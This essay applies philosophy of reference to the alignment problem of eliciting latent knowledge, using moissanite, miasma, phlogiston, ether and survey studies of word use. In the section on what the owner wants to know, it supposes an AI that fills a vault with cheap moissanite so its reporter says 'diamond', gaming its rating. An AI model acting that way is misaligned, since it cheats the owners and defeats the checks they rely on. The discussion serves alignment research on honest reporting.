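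An externalist looks instead at the stones that people have called diamonds. Suppose that 998 of every 1,000 were crystalline carbon and the other two were glass that fooled somebody. Some such mistakes are certain, since jewellers have used lead-glass imitations since about 1700, according to CAMEO, the materials database of the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston. Because most of the samples are still crystalline carbon, the externalist takes "diamond" to mean that material. Cubic zirconia is zirconium oxide and moissanite is silicon carbide, so neither is a diamond, regardless of how the moissanite performed on the three tests.

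### A fourth test

Suppose the owner learns about double refraction. Some crystals, including moissanite but not diamond, split light into two rays, so the edges of the far facets look double when seen through the stone. The owner adds a fourth test to the model, with a probability of 0.0001 that a diamond shows doubling and 0.5 that anything else does.

| Object | As "diamond", three tests | As "not diamond", three tests | As "diamond", four tests | As "not diamond", four tests |
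|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, mined or laboratory-grown | −0.11 | −6.73 | −0.11 | −7.42 |
| Moissanite | −0.11 | −6.73 | −9.32 | −7.42 |
| Cubic zirconia | −4.71 | −2.83 | −4.71 | −3.53 |

The correct answer for moissanite is now "no". The results are about seven times more probable if the stone isn't a diamond.

Neither score for moissanite is good, though. The owner's model gives this combination of results a probability of only 0.0006 even if the stone isn't a diamond. A standard that required a close fit might leave the question with no correct answer in the owner's terms, which would be too strict. "Not diamond" includes glass and everything else that isn't a diamond, so a poor fit there is mostly a reason for the owner to divide the category.

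The score also leaves out how common the owner thinks fakes are. An owner who believed that 99% of delivered stones were genuine would start from odds of 99 to 1 and, after seeing all four results, end up at about 15 to 1 in favour of a diamond. A human simulator with access to the test results would therefore report a diamond. The latent-variable standard gives the other answer because it leaves the owner's belief about fakes out of the role, just as it leaves out the guard's 1% estimate of tampering.

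### Is the gemmology right?

The example depends on moissanite passing for diamond. In *Synthetic Moissanite*, Nassau, McClure and colleagues (1997) tested the material with thermal probes shortly before it went on sale. They tested 23 cut stones on four instruments and another ten on a partly different set of instruments, and every stone registered as diamond. This happens because the probes respond to thermal inertia, and the two materials have overlapping ranges of it. Nassau sat on the board of the company that sold the stones, but GIA was still describing the same confusion in 2020.

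Moissanite would pass the other two tests as well. It scores 9¼ on the Mohs hardness scale, against 10 for diamond and 5 to 6 for lead glass, so it scratches glass. It also sparkles, because it disperses light into colours more than twice as strongly as diamond, though a trained eye might find the sparkle too colourful. Cubic zirconia, at 8 to 8½, scratches glass too, so the invented 0.2 for the scratch test is reasonable only if most of the imitations the owner has in mind are glass.

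Double refraction distinguishes moissanite from diamond, but it is easy to miss. The doubling disappears when someone looks straight along one axis of the crystal, and Nassau and colleagues found that the cutters had aligned this axis with the natural viewing direction in all 23 stones. An owner who only looks down through the top will see no doubling, and the moissanite's four-test scores then become −0.11 and −7.42, the same as a real diamond's. So the correct answer under the latent-variable standard depends on whether the owner's model of the test includes tilting the stone.

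The answer also depends heavily on the figure of 0.0001. If the owner put the chance of seeing doubling in a diamond above roughly 1 in 1,500, moissanite would count as a diamond again. Someone could reasonably be that unsure. Diamonds under internal strain can show a pattern in a polariscope, an instrument for viewing a stone between two polarising filters, and a beginner might mistake the pattern for double refraction.

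Even a careful owner could be fooled in the future. Silicon carbide also has a cubic crystal form, which is closer in structure to diamond than the forms used in jewellery. In 1997 this form was yellow, and nobody could grow it in large pieces. YourGemologist, an online guide, warns that the magnifying-glass test would stop working if manufacturers ever produced it for jewellery. The owner would then need another test, such as weighing the stone. Moissanite is less dense than diamond, so a round stone 6.5 millimetres across weighs about 0.91 carats instead of 1.00.

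### Whose model?

Suppose the owner knows three tests for diamond and the owner's sister, a jeweller, knows four. Both look at the same moissanite and ask the reporter whether it is a diamond. Under the latent-variable standard, the correct answer is "yes" for the owner and "no" for the sister.

If the owner says "It's a diamond" and the sister says "No, it isn't", they are disagreeing, and the owner will probably give in once she tilts the stone and shows why. Burge's patient gives in to his doctor in the same way. A defender of the standard could consistently say that the owner and the sister are asking different questions because each has a private concept, but then they would have nothing to disagree about.

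Perhaps the standard should use everyone's knowledge instead of one person's. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all humans share one Bayes net, but they suggest that where people understand different things, each person should label the cases they can follow. They also mention an informal combination of all the models. A combined model would include the sister's fourth test, chemistry, and the means to identify silicon carbide directly, so it would give the same answer as the externalist.

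This reply works for diamonds because human scientists already know what diamonds are made of, so pooling human knowledge can settle a dispute between an owner and a jeweller. In Archimedes' time, however, even a combined model of everything anyone knew would have counted Putnam's false gold as gold. The hard cases in ELK resemble the gold case because the AI understands something that no human does, so pooling human knowledge can't settle a dispute between humanity and the AI.

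A related suggestion is to use the model the owner would have after learning more. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants extend people's understanding in this way, but they worry that a better model might no longer contain familiar variables such as "diamond". They add in a footnote that keeping the variable but changing its meaning would be just as bad, and possibly worse, because people might not notice.

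The latent-variable standard makes it hard to say whether the owner's "diamond" changed its meaning when double refraction entered the model. If the new test is part of the variable's role, the role has changed, and the earlier "yes" correctly answered a slightly different question. If the role stays fixed at three tests and the fact about refraction is only a hypothesis about diamonds, the moissanite is still a diamond even after the owner has seen the doubling and changed their mind. Neither matches the natural description, which is that the owner had been wrong about the stone and found out. An externalist can give that description. So could someone whose fixed role was vaguer, such as "whatever makes these stones behave alike", but that is already close to Putnam's rule.

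The answer also depends on how the model divides up the evidence. Suppose the owner buys a second thermal probe and treats its readings as independent of the first. With four kinds of test and two probes, the moissanite scores −9.33 as a diamond and −11.33 as something else, so it again counts as a diamond. But the readings aren't independent, because both probes respond to the same property. If one misidentifies a stone as diamond, the other will too, just as all the probes misidentified the stones that Nassau and colleagues tested. A standard that takes its answers from the owner's model will repeat the model's mistake.

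### Whose samples, and what kind of sameness?

Externalists have a similar problem, because they have to say whose samples count. Suppose a crooked dealer supplied all 1,000 "diamonds" that the people of a town have handled, and 950 of them are moissanite. The town got the word from elsewhere, through a chain of speakers that leads back to carbon stones. On Kripke's account the word therefore still refers to carbon stones, and the 950 are fakes. That seems right in the first year of the fraud but much less clear after two centuries. On Devitt's view, later contact with samples can change a word's referent, which would at some point favour moissanite.

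Still, the two kinds of dependence aren't equally troublesome. The owner's answer changes whenever the owner reads a book about gems, while the externalist's answer changes only if the stones a whole community deals with change, or the history of the word does.

The "yes" for a laboratory-grown diamond is open to doubt because, before anyone could make diamonds, every genuine sample was both crystalline carbon and a product of nature. The samples alone can't show which of these properties a new stone must share to count as a diamond, just as samples of water couldn't show whether "water" referred to H₂O or to oxygen.

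Writers on AI usually define diamond in terms of carbon. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on AI alignment, uses making diamonds as its sample goal because the definition seems crisp. It measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* adds that a carbon atom has six protons and any number of neutrons, so a stone made from a rarer isotope would count. It allows any crisp definition, but people's judgements are still a check, because the definition's author must be confident that the AI won't maximise it with things people don't intuitively see as diamonds.

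Regulators and jewellers have had to decide the matter for practical reasons, and they disagree with one another. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) set out what the Commission considers misleading in selling jewellery. They define a diamond as a mineral made essentially of pure carbon, crystallised in the cubic system. The Commission removed the word "natural" from this definition in 2018.

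An international standard published in 2015 took the opposite position. It defined a diamond as "created by nature", so the word without further description always implies a natural stone, a definition welcomed by CIBJO (2015), the World Jewellery Confederation. The argument continues. In September 2026, CIBJO adopted "synthetic" as its preferred term for manufactured diamonds, reversing its 2010 acceptance of "laboratory-grown", according to IDEX Online's *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns*.

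No chemical discovery would settle this dispute, because the two sides agree about what the stones are made of. The criterion for being the same kind of stone also differs from gem to gem. The FTC no longer requires a diamond to be natural, but it reserves the plain words "ruby", "sapphire" and "emerald" for mined stones and defines a pearl as something formed without human intervention. It also objects to a seller calling a stone simply a "diamond" if it has fewer than 17 polished facets, although facets don't change what the stone is made of.

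These are rules against deceiving customers, so they are better evidence of what buyers expect than of what a word refers to. But they do suggest that "the same kind as the samples" is incomplete until someone says what purpose the comparison serves. Mineralogists have a similar argument, though they classify things for different purposes. Some diamonds formed around dying stars, some in the Earth's mantle and some in meteorite impacts. According to Slashdot's *Scientists and Philosopher Team Up, Propose a New Way To Categorize Minerals*, the official classification treats them all as one mineral, and a proposed alternative would take their origins into account.

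Moissanite, a manufactured crystal of silicon carbide, is still not a diamond under any of these definitions, whether they are based on composition or origin.

### The general condition

Let R be the set of things that best fit the role of "diamond" in the asker's model, and let N be the set of things that share the underlying nature of the samples. The latent-variable standard gives "yes" for whatever is in R, and the externalist standard for whatever is in N. They give different answers about an object x when

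x is in R but not in N, or x is in N but not in R.

For an owner who knows three tests, the moissanite is in R but not in N. A thing belongs to this group if it matches the samples on everything the asker's model covers but differs from them in something the model leaves out.

The opposite case arises when an owner with the three original tests is also convinced that diamonds come out of the ground. This owner's model assigns a 0.0001 chance that a diamond came from a factory and a 0.5 chance that anything else did. A laboratory-grown diamond that passes the three tests then scores −9.32 as a diamond and −7.42 as something else, the same scores moissanite had after the double-refraction test. The latent-variable standard therefore gives "no", while an externalist who goes by composition says "yes".

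More detail in the asker's model therefore doesn't always make the two standards agree. A true belief about diamonds, such as the one about refraction, can remove imitations from R, but a false belief can remove real diamonds. For example, diamonds burn if they get hot enough in oxygen, but an owner might be as sure that they can't burn as the last owner was about factories. No real diamond would then be the best fit for that owner's variable, so under the latent-variable standard nothing in the world would count as a diamond for that owner. Leaving such beliefs out of the role would avoid this result, but the obvious way to choose which ones to leave out is to look at what the samples are really like.

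The two kinds of disagreement also carry different risks. If an object is in N but not in R, the owner hears that a real diamond isn't one and may throw away something valuable. If it is in R but not in N, the owner hears that all is well, and an AI that searches for highly rated plans would have a reason to find such objects.

### What does the owner want to know?

Suppose the AI buys the vault's stones as well as guarding them, and its rating depends on whether the reporter reports that they are diamonds. When moissanite was launched, its makers planned to charge 5% to 10% of the retail price of a comparable diamond. If the correct answer is the one that fits the owner's three tests, the AI can fill the vault with moissanite and save at least 90% of the money, and a perfectly accurate reporter will report that every pedestal holds a diamond. Most owners would think they had been cheated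 with the reporter's help.

Asking whether anything abnormal has happened might not expose this. The stone is the one the courier delivered, it looks the same today as yesterday because nobody has touched it, and it conducts heat for ordinary physical reasons. When a thief swaps a diamond for a fake, the removal of the original alone makes the answer clear, but here there was never another stone. The explanation for the purchase is odd, since the AI chose the stone because it could pass the tests, but an honest jeweller who recommends moissanite chooses it for much the same reason.

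Whether an owner would mind a substitute depends on what they want the stone for. Someone who wants a pretty object under a spotlight would be nearly as well served by moissanite as by a diamond. A manufacturer who wants a hard cutting edge could use a laboratory-grown diamond but might find moissanite too soft. An investor in natural stones would be unhappy with either. Someone who inherited a ring wants the stone their grandmother wore, so even another mined diamond of the same size would not replace it.

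The correct answer depends partly on the reason for asking, as Putnam allowed. If an investor and a physicist each ask whether a laboratory-grown stone is a diamond, "no" could be a fair answer to the investor and "yes" to the physicist.

But an owner's purposes don't make moissanite count as a diamond. The owner who only wants sparkle would say "It isn't a diamond, but it'll do" on learning that the stone on the pedestal is moissanite. Wanting only sparkle makes it unimportant to the owner whether the stone is a diamond, but doesn't change the answer. The latent-variable view can describe this equally well, because an owner whose utility depends on sparkle should ask about the variable for sparkle, and so has no reason to adjust the value of the variable for "diamond".

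For the vault, this favours the externalist's answer about moissanite, at least when the owner values the stone for more than the tests can show. The forged engraving in Johannesburg is some evidence that buyers often do, because a forger would have little reason to copy the number of a genuine report if customers cared only about hardness and sparkle. But a buyer may want a real diamond only because the next buyer will. Gems are also an unusually favourable case, because samples are plentiful and their chemistry is well understood, which is much less true of artefacts, social institutions and words like "safe".

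A reporter could also avoid much of the trouble by saying more than "yes" or "no". "It passes all your tests, but it isn't made of the same material as other diamonds" would be useful to the investor, the manufacturer and the owner who likes sparkle, and none of them would need chemistry to understand it. To give that answer, the reporter has to know both how the owner's tests would turn out and what the stones that fixed the meaning of "diamond" were made of. Training on the owner's labels rewards it only for the first.

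## What if a human concept matches nothing, or two things?

Diamonds exist, and most of the stones people have called diamonds share one nature. But people have also had concepts that match nothing, and have used one word for two different things. These cases seem to favour the latent-variable view, because a variable can be part of someone's model even if nothing in the world corresponds to it.

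### Ghosts

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI with an accurate model has no variable for their happiness, so it is unclear what the AI should do.

Demski replies that the plain example seems harmless, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about making them happy. Demski then makes the problem harder by imagining someone whose whole community tries to please the ghosts of its ancestors, and who uses ghosts to explain why honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives matter. Learning that there are no ghosts would matter a great deal to this person. This still needn't be a problem for the AI, as long as the person's existing beliefs determine how they would react to the news and the AI can work out that reaction.

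The difficult case is someone who doesn't trust their own reaction. They might keep their values and drop the explanation. They might give up everything they had explained by ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have reached without believing in ghosts. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose, and considers this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

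This is a serious difficulty for an AI that acts on people's values, but a much smaller one for a reporter. The correct answer to "Are there ghosts?" is "no", even if that upsets the person asking. Under the latent-variable standard, the answer is "no" because a believer's model normally includes houses without ghosts, and every house in the AI's model maps to one of those. An externalist would answer "no" because the things people have taken for ghosts were loose shutters, dreams and hoaxes.

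If asked "Is my grandmother's ghost happy?", a good reporter would answer that there is no ghost, since "yes" and "no" both suggest that there is one.

Some questions rest on a mistake and still have an answer. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, borrows an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. Someone at a party sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the question is still about that man, and other guests can answer it. In a second case, the chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party and asks the same question. If the rumour is false, his question isn't about anyone.

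So a reporter needs to know whether the person asking has something particular in mind. If a family calls whatever knocks in the attic "the ghost" and asks whether the ghost is back tonight, a good answer might be "Yes, but what you call the ghost is a loose shutter."

### Miasma and the poisoner

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its human overseers blame miasma, bad air once thought to rise from rotting matter. The researchers wouldn't accept this case as a convincing failure of a training method, because the human model of miasma is too crude to support unambiguous statements. They call deciding what the AI should do "a philosophical rather than ML problem".

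Intuitively, they would want the AI to answer that miasma was present if ten people fell ill at a party and miasma was the only way people explained that kind of correlation. They would not want that answer if a bioterrorist had looked up the guest list and poisoned all ten, even though people might blame miasma.

Their reason is very close to Putnam's same-kind rule. They think "miasma" should describe the real thing that usually causes these clusters of illness. Earlier outbreaks are the samples, and infection is the underlying nature. The poisoned guests resemble the samples only on the surface, as moissanite resembles diamond. The belief that miasma is bad air doesn't change the answer.

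The latent-variable standard can give the same answers, though less securely. Suppose the believers expect five things if miasma was present, and are 90% confident of each:

| What they expect of miasma | If the cause was infection | If the cause was poison |
|---|---|---|
| People at the same party fall ill together | Right | Right |
| Guests who ate nothing fall ill too | Right | Wrong |
| Airing the room would have helped | Right | Wrong |
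| A relative who nurses a guest at home stays well | Wrong | Right |
| Clearing the rubbish heap next door would have prevented it | Wrong | Wrong |

The believers also know about poison, and if a poisoner was at work, their expectations about poison are right on all five points. If the cause was infection, their expectations about miasma are right on three points and those about poison on only two. So "miasma" is the best translation of infection, and "poison" is the best translation of the poisoner's work. But miasma fits infection better by only one point. If the believers were just as sure that a party on a windy hilltop would have been safe from miasma, both ideas would fit infection on three points out of six.

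The rival view, which a modern doctor would hold, is that there was no miasma at either party because miasma does not exist. The idea that rotting matter makes the air bad is central to the concept, and nothing of that kind causes flu.

But a plain "no" could badly mislead the believers. Suppose that before the party they put the chance of miasma there at 1 in 100 and the chance of a poisoner at 1 in 10,000. They think either would make all ten guests ill, and that otherwise each guest has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being ill, so the chance of ten illnesses by coincidence is 10⁻²⁰. When all ten fall ill, they are about 99% sure that miasma was the cause. If the AI then answers that there was no miasma, they will be practically certain that someone poisoned the guests, and they may hang the cook for it.

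A plain "yes" would encourage them to clear the rubbish heap, which won't help. They already held that mistaken belief, though, and the answer would still distinguish an infection from a murder.

The AI doesn't have to choose between these. In Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, one possible answer to "Is there a cat in the room?" is that there was until recently, but it has probably just left. Similarly, the AI could answer that the guests' illness had the same cause as earlier outbreaks of flu, but that the cause isn't bad air. The believers could understand this without knowing what a virus is. Narrow elicitation doesn't require this much explanation, but an answer like this would prevent both mistakes.

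### Phlogiston, ether, mass and jade

The history of science offers real cases of one world model replacing another. The table lists the answers each standard supports to questions asked in the old terms.

| Question | Latent-variable standard | Externalist standard |
|---|---|---|
| Does burning charcoal give off phlogiston? | "Yes" if the role is only a pattern of reactions; it rests on a mistake if something must leave the charcoal | It rests on a mistake, but only if a description helps to fix the referent |
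| Is there dephlogisticated air in this jar of oxygen? | Yes | Yes, if the question is about the gas in the jar |
| Is there ether between the Sun and the Earth? | "Yes" if the role is carrying light; it rests on a mistake if the carrier must be mechanical | Disputed, for much the same reason |
| Does a body's mass stay the same as it speeds up? | It rests on a mistake, because "mass" covers two quantities | The same |
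| Is this jadeite bracelet jade? | Yes | Yes, if "jade" can cover two minerals |

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that combustible things contain phlogiston and release it when they burn. If "releases phlogiston" is translated as "combines with oxygen", much of the old theory still works. For example, a candle in a sealed jar goes out. A phlogiston chemist would say that the air can't absorb any more phlogiston, and we would say that there is too little oxygen left. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, Ladyman (2011) argues that the theory described the world's causal structure correctly to some extent, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring.

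The translation works less well for weight. Most metals get heavier when they turn to powder in hot air, which is odd if they are losing phlogiston. According to *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025), chemists commonly explained this by assuming phlogiston was lighter than air, but had no independent way to test the assumption.

A purely causal theory of reference has even more trouble here. Hao points out that if "phlogiston" means whatever causes combustion, it refers to oxygen, and so phlogiston exists. Putnam suggested that we give past speakers the benefit of the doubt by assuming they would accept reasonable corrections to their descriptions. Niels Bohr was wrong about electrons in some ways but later changed his description of them, so his word "electron" referred to electrons. Putnam thought it would be unreasonable to correct the description of phlogiston until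 it fit oxygen. Hao objects that Putnam doesn't explain what makes a correction reasonable.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley produced oxygen by focusing sunlight on mercuric oxide. The gas was much better than ordinary air for breathing and for burning candles. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that what Priestley's phrase referred to varied from one use to the next. On this view, as described in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford, 2003), Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas that made his breathing feel light and easy, but to nothing when he meant whatever fitted the phlogiston theory. Hao accepts that some uses may be ambiguous, but thinks Priestley was clearly talking about oxygen whenever he described his experiments.

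Chemists at the time seem to have managed well enough. *Reference, natural kinds and elements* notes that "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into other names for oxygen, although the rival theory had no equivalent for "dephlogisticated".

So a translation can work for one variable and fail for another that is closely connected to it. The mismatch score M(φ) adds up the mismatches across a person's whole model, so it can't show that "dephlogisticated air" translates well while "phlogiston" doesn't. The latent-variable standard needs a separate score for the part of the model that each question depends on.

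Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through the ether, a medium that filled space. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg have suggested that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because the field does what the ether was supposed to do. Stathis Psillos reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the ether's mechanical nature wasn't essential to its role. But Stanford points out that James Clerk Maxwell, the leading physicist of electromagnetism, explicitly considered it essential. Maxwell argued that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some material substance along the way.

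Letting people decide for themselves which beliefs are essential to a concept's role gives the result most people now accept for Maxwell's ether, that it doesn't exist. But another example from Stanford makes this test look unreliable. In the 1890s the biologist August Weismann insisted that the hereditary material in cell nuclei must be divided differently among different cells, because otherwise the cells couldn't develop different properties. We now know that most cells in the body carry the same hereditary material. If Weismann's own judgement decided which beliefs were essential, his term referred to nothing, even though he had correctly located the hereditary material in the nucleus.

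In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that nothing seems to determine exactly which assumptions define a theoretical term. He argues that this usually doesn't matter, because the imprecision doesn't normally make it unclear what the term refers to. But it does matter for "ether", because a single disputed assumption determines what, if anything, the word refers to.

Rivat more cautiously treats a term as referring only if its supposed referent can be specified within the range where the theory's predictions are accurate. The ether was supposed to have a molecular structure too fine for anyone at the time to test, but there was good evidence at larger scales that light behaved like a wave. An AI could therefore tell a Victorian physicist that light waves are real but that nothing mechanical carries them.

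"Mass" is a problem because it matches too much. Physicists who use Einstein's theory of relativity can distinguish a body's rest mass, m₀, from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Newton's followers had one word and believed things that are true of different quantities. Momentum equals mass times velocity if "mass" means relativistic mass, but mass is independent of speed only if it means rest mass. Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), proposed that the Newtonian word partially referred to both. On this account, a statement is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise it is neither.

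A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. If a Newtonian asks whether its mass is more than half a kilogram, the answer is "yes", and if they ask whether it is more than 2 kilograms, the answer is "no". But if they ask whether it is more than 1.1 kilograms, neither answer is correct. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by only about 5 micrograms per kilogram, so few Newtonians would have noticed a problem.

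Both standards have the same difficulty with mass. The samples can't show which quantity the word refers to, because every body Newtonians ever weighed had both quantities. There are also two candidate translations, and each preserves a different part of the role. The natural solution for the latent-variable standard is to answer "yes" or "no" only when all the best translations agree, which amounts to Field's rule.

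Jade is less troublesome. Putnam noted that the word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough stones that people carve and polish, so both fill the role of jade in an ordinary buyer's model. Under the same-kind rule, however, jadeite wouldn't be jade if nine out of ten samples were nephrite. Putnam avoids this result by letting the word cover both. The standards still differ if a buyer asks whether a jadeite bracelet and a nephrite bracelet are made of the same stuff. If the buyer's model has only one variable for the material, the latent-variable standard gives "yes", while an externalist would say "no".

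### Can externalism explain empty concepts?

If "jade" can cover two minerals, an externalist has to explain why "ghost" doesn't cover the shutters, dreams and hoaxes that people take for ghosts. The obvious explanation, however, relies on a description in the speaker's head: a ghost is supposed to be a dead person, whereas jade is only supposed to be a certain sort of stone.

Miasma raises the same difficulty. People blamed bad air for cholera, which spreads mainly through contaminated water, and for malaria, which mosquitoes carry. These illnesses have the same cause as flu only if "infection" counts as one kind of cause. A broader kind, such as "something harmful that gets into the body", would also include the poison. The samples alone can't determine how broad the kind should be.

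An externalist therefore can't fully explain why a concept is empty without using some description. For theoretical terms, Hao and Rivat both accept this and propose theories that mix causal and descriptive conditions. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* suggests that different chemical theories may even require incompatible theories of reference.

But the description may not need to include much. Hao adapts an example in which a gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds his teacup broken. Hao argues that the gardener can't sensibly say whether Snowwhite is responsible unless he has worked out something about the culprit, perhaps from teeth marks or footprints. But suppose an AI knows that a rabbit ate the lettuces and a cat broke the cup. If the gardener asks it whether Snowwhite broke the cup, the correct answer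 is surely "no", even though he knows almost nothing about Snowwhite.

Externalism works best when people have had direct contact with the thing in question. Priestley had a jar of oxygen, so his word could refer to it even though his theory was wrong. Chemists and physicists had no samples of phlogiston or ether and inferred them from their supposed effects. Something always causes the effects, so what such a word refers to, if anything, depends more on the description. Many questions people would want to ask an AI are also about hidden causes, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera.

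### When a translation is too poor to use

Demski wants an AI to fail gracefully when a human concept has no good translation, and would prefer this to follow from the AI's goal rather than from an extra rule. The latent-variable standard relies on an extra rule that a question has no correct answer if even the best map has a large mismatch, but it doesn't specify how large the mismatch must be.

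The human's own model might provide a limit. In a Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues give their imaginary humans catch-all categories for confusing patterns. Suppose the people who believe in miasma also have a catch-all, "something we have no name for", and that it gives each of their five expectations a 50% chance of being right. Its score is then 5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −3.47, whatever happens. The score for miasma depends on how many expectations turn out to be right:

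| Expectations that are right | Score for "miasma" at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.53 |
| 4 | −2.72 |
| 3 | −4.92 |

With only three expectations right, "miasma" scores lower than the catch-all, so the best translation of the infection is now "something we have no name for". The poisoner's work still translates as "poison". The believers' confidence determines the cut-off, so nobody has to choose one. If they had been only 60% confident of each expectation, "miasma" would have scored −3.37 and narrowly beaten the catch-all. A concept is therefore more likely to survive a change of theory if people are less confident in their beliefs about it.

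This is the sort of graceful failure Demski wants, but it works only for people whose models include a catch-all. It also gives them little information. "Something you have no name for made the guests ill" would stop them from hanging the cook, but they would also want to know that the same thing caused earlier outbreaks. The AI can tell them that only by comparing this outbreak with the earlier ones, as an externalist would.

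Demski's own proposal leaves more to the people asking. Demski thinks they must say what would count as a more accurate model of hidden variables, because those variables may not objectively exist. By their standards for good reasoning, it might even be better to drop a variable such as depression. It does seem up to people whether to keep using a concept. People who learned about viruses could drop the word "miasma" or keep it for infections, much as physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "indivisible", after learning to split atoms. But their choice wouldn't change what had made the guests ill.

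## Do people use their words as externalism predicts?

Kripke and Putnam both relied on what people would say. Putnam expected us to deny that the liquid on Twin Earth is water, and Kripke expected us to agree that "Gödel" would still name the man who stole the proof. Most philosophers had these reactions, but the person questioning a reporter usually won't be a philosopher. If ordinary people use "diamond" for anything that looks and behaves like a diamond, a reporter that follows the externalist standard will answer a different question from the one they asked.

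### How much H₂O is in tea?

If a liquid's hidden nature determines whether the word "water" applies to it, people should call a liquid "water" when they think it contains H₂O, or at least enough H₂O. Malt (1994) tested this in *Water Is Not H2O* by asking people how much H₂O was in various liquids, only some of which people call water. The paper's four experiments involved 159 undergraduates.

Students' beliefs about how much H₂O a liquid contains didn't predict well whether they called it "water". Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that the students judged tea to be 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%. Any H₂O cut-off low enough to include salt water would therefore include tea as well. Correcting the students' chemistry wouldn't help, since tea does contain a higher proportion of H₂O than sea water.

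Malt's results quantify Chomsky's point about tea, and Putnam's answer to it still applies. He allowed people's interests to determine which kind of sameness matters. People may also avoid calling tea "water" just because "tea" is more informative. Malt studied how people apply a word given what they already believe, whereas externalists are mainly interested in what happens when those beliefs turn out to be false.

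### Robot cats

Early experiments asked about single animals, such as whether a horse painted black and white was a horse or a zebra, and found that people mostly went by the animal's nature rather than its looks. In *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested how people respond to discoveries about a whole kind, including Putnam's story in which all cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars.

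Twenty-eight undergraduates in London took part in the first experiment, and 37 took part in the second. The students read stories about cats, tigers, water, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks, and marked statements about each story true or false. In the cat stories, the reader owns a pet called Tibby. Two of the statements were "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars". The table gives the share of students who accepted statements like these, averaged over the seven kinds, with the first experiment's result before the second's.

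| Discovery | Accepted "Tibby is a cat" | Accepted "Tibby is not a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites in cats' fur make the miaowing noise | 91%, 94% | 8%, 7% |
| Tibby is a robot, but other cats are mammals | 49%, 51% | 76%, 64% |
| All cats are robots | 87%, 90% | 38%, 23% |

The last row mostly supports Putnam against Katz, who doubted that people would keep calling the robots cats. In the first experiment, 92% also accepted the statement "Cats do exist", again averaged over the seven kinds.

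Braisby and colleagues nonetheless take their results as evidence against Kripke and Putnam. They read the theory as requiring every conventional use of a word to follow the hidden nature of what it names once people know that nature, and many answers did not. Some students also contradicted themselves. When all cats were robots, students either accepted both statements about Tibby or rejected both in 31% of the pairs of answers in the first experiment and 15% in the second. In the second experiment, 27 of the 37 students said it was inconsistent to do this, but they did it about as often as the others. Braisby and colleagues suggest that "cat" has one sense tied to the animals people have been calling cats, and another tied to properties such as being a feline mammal.

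The wording may explain some of the contradictions. Each statement about Tibby ends with something that is true in the story, which could make the whole sentence sound right. With the plain statements "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist", only 4% and 7% of the pairs were contradictory. Braisby and colleagues explain that difference another way, saying that "Cats do exist" is easy to accept if one takes it to be about those particular animals, whatever they are.

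The middle row is harder for an externalist to explain. Tibby is a single impostor among genuine cats, like a moissanite among diamonds, and about half of the students were still willing to call her a cat. More of them accepted that she wasn't one, as externalism predicts, but the margin was smaller than Putnam would have expected.

### Names across cultures

In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues tested Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt. They predicted that Westerners would be more likely than East Asians to give Kripke's answer, because psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes.

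The participants were 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. They read two stories like Kripke's, one of them set in China, and said whether someone using the name was talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who stole the credit. The Western students gave Kripke's answer in an average of 1.13 of the two stories (about 57%), and the Chinese students in 0.63 (about 32%). The groups hardly differed (1.23 and 1.32) on two other stories, in which nobody fitted the description attached to the name.

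So even among the Americans, only a narrow majority gave Kripke's supposedly obvious answer. But critics pointed out that "Who is John talking about?" is ambiguous, since it could mean either whom John has in mind or whom his word names. Later experiments removed this ambiguity and still found variation.

Another objection is that Chinese and Japanese have no word for "the", so a phrase that picks out one person in English may be vaguer in translation. When *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* controlled for this, Japanese speakers no longer seemed to differ from English speakers. But vagueness in translation can't explain the original result, because the students in Hong Kong read the stories in English.

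Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failure from 2018 and a partial success from 2020. The 2020 attempt reproduced the original pattern, but the people who rejected Kripke's answers weren't consistently following descriptions. In five more recent online studies with over 2,000 speakers of Mandarin, the difference showed up clearly in the Gödel story but not consistently in stories about Twin Earth. The difference therefore probably has little bearing on words like "water" and "diamond".

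In the Mandarin studies, people gave much the same pattern of answers about invented words for tools and games as about names and natural kinds. Because these words are so different, the test may be measuring something other than how each of them refers.

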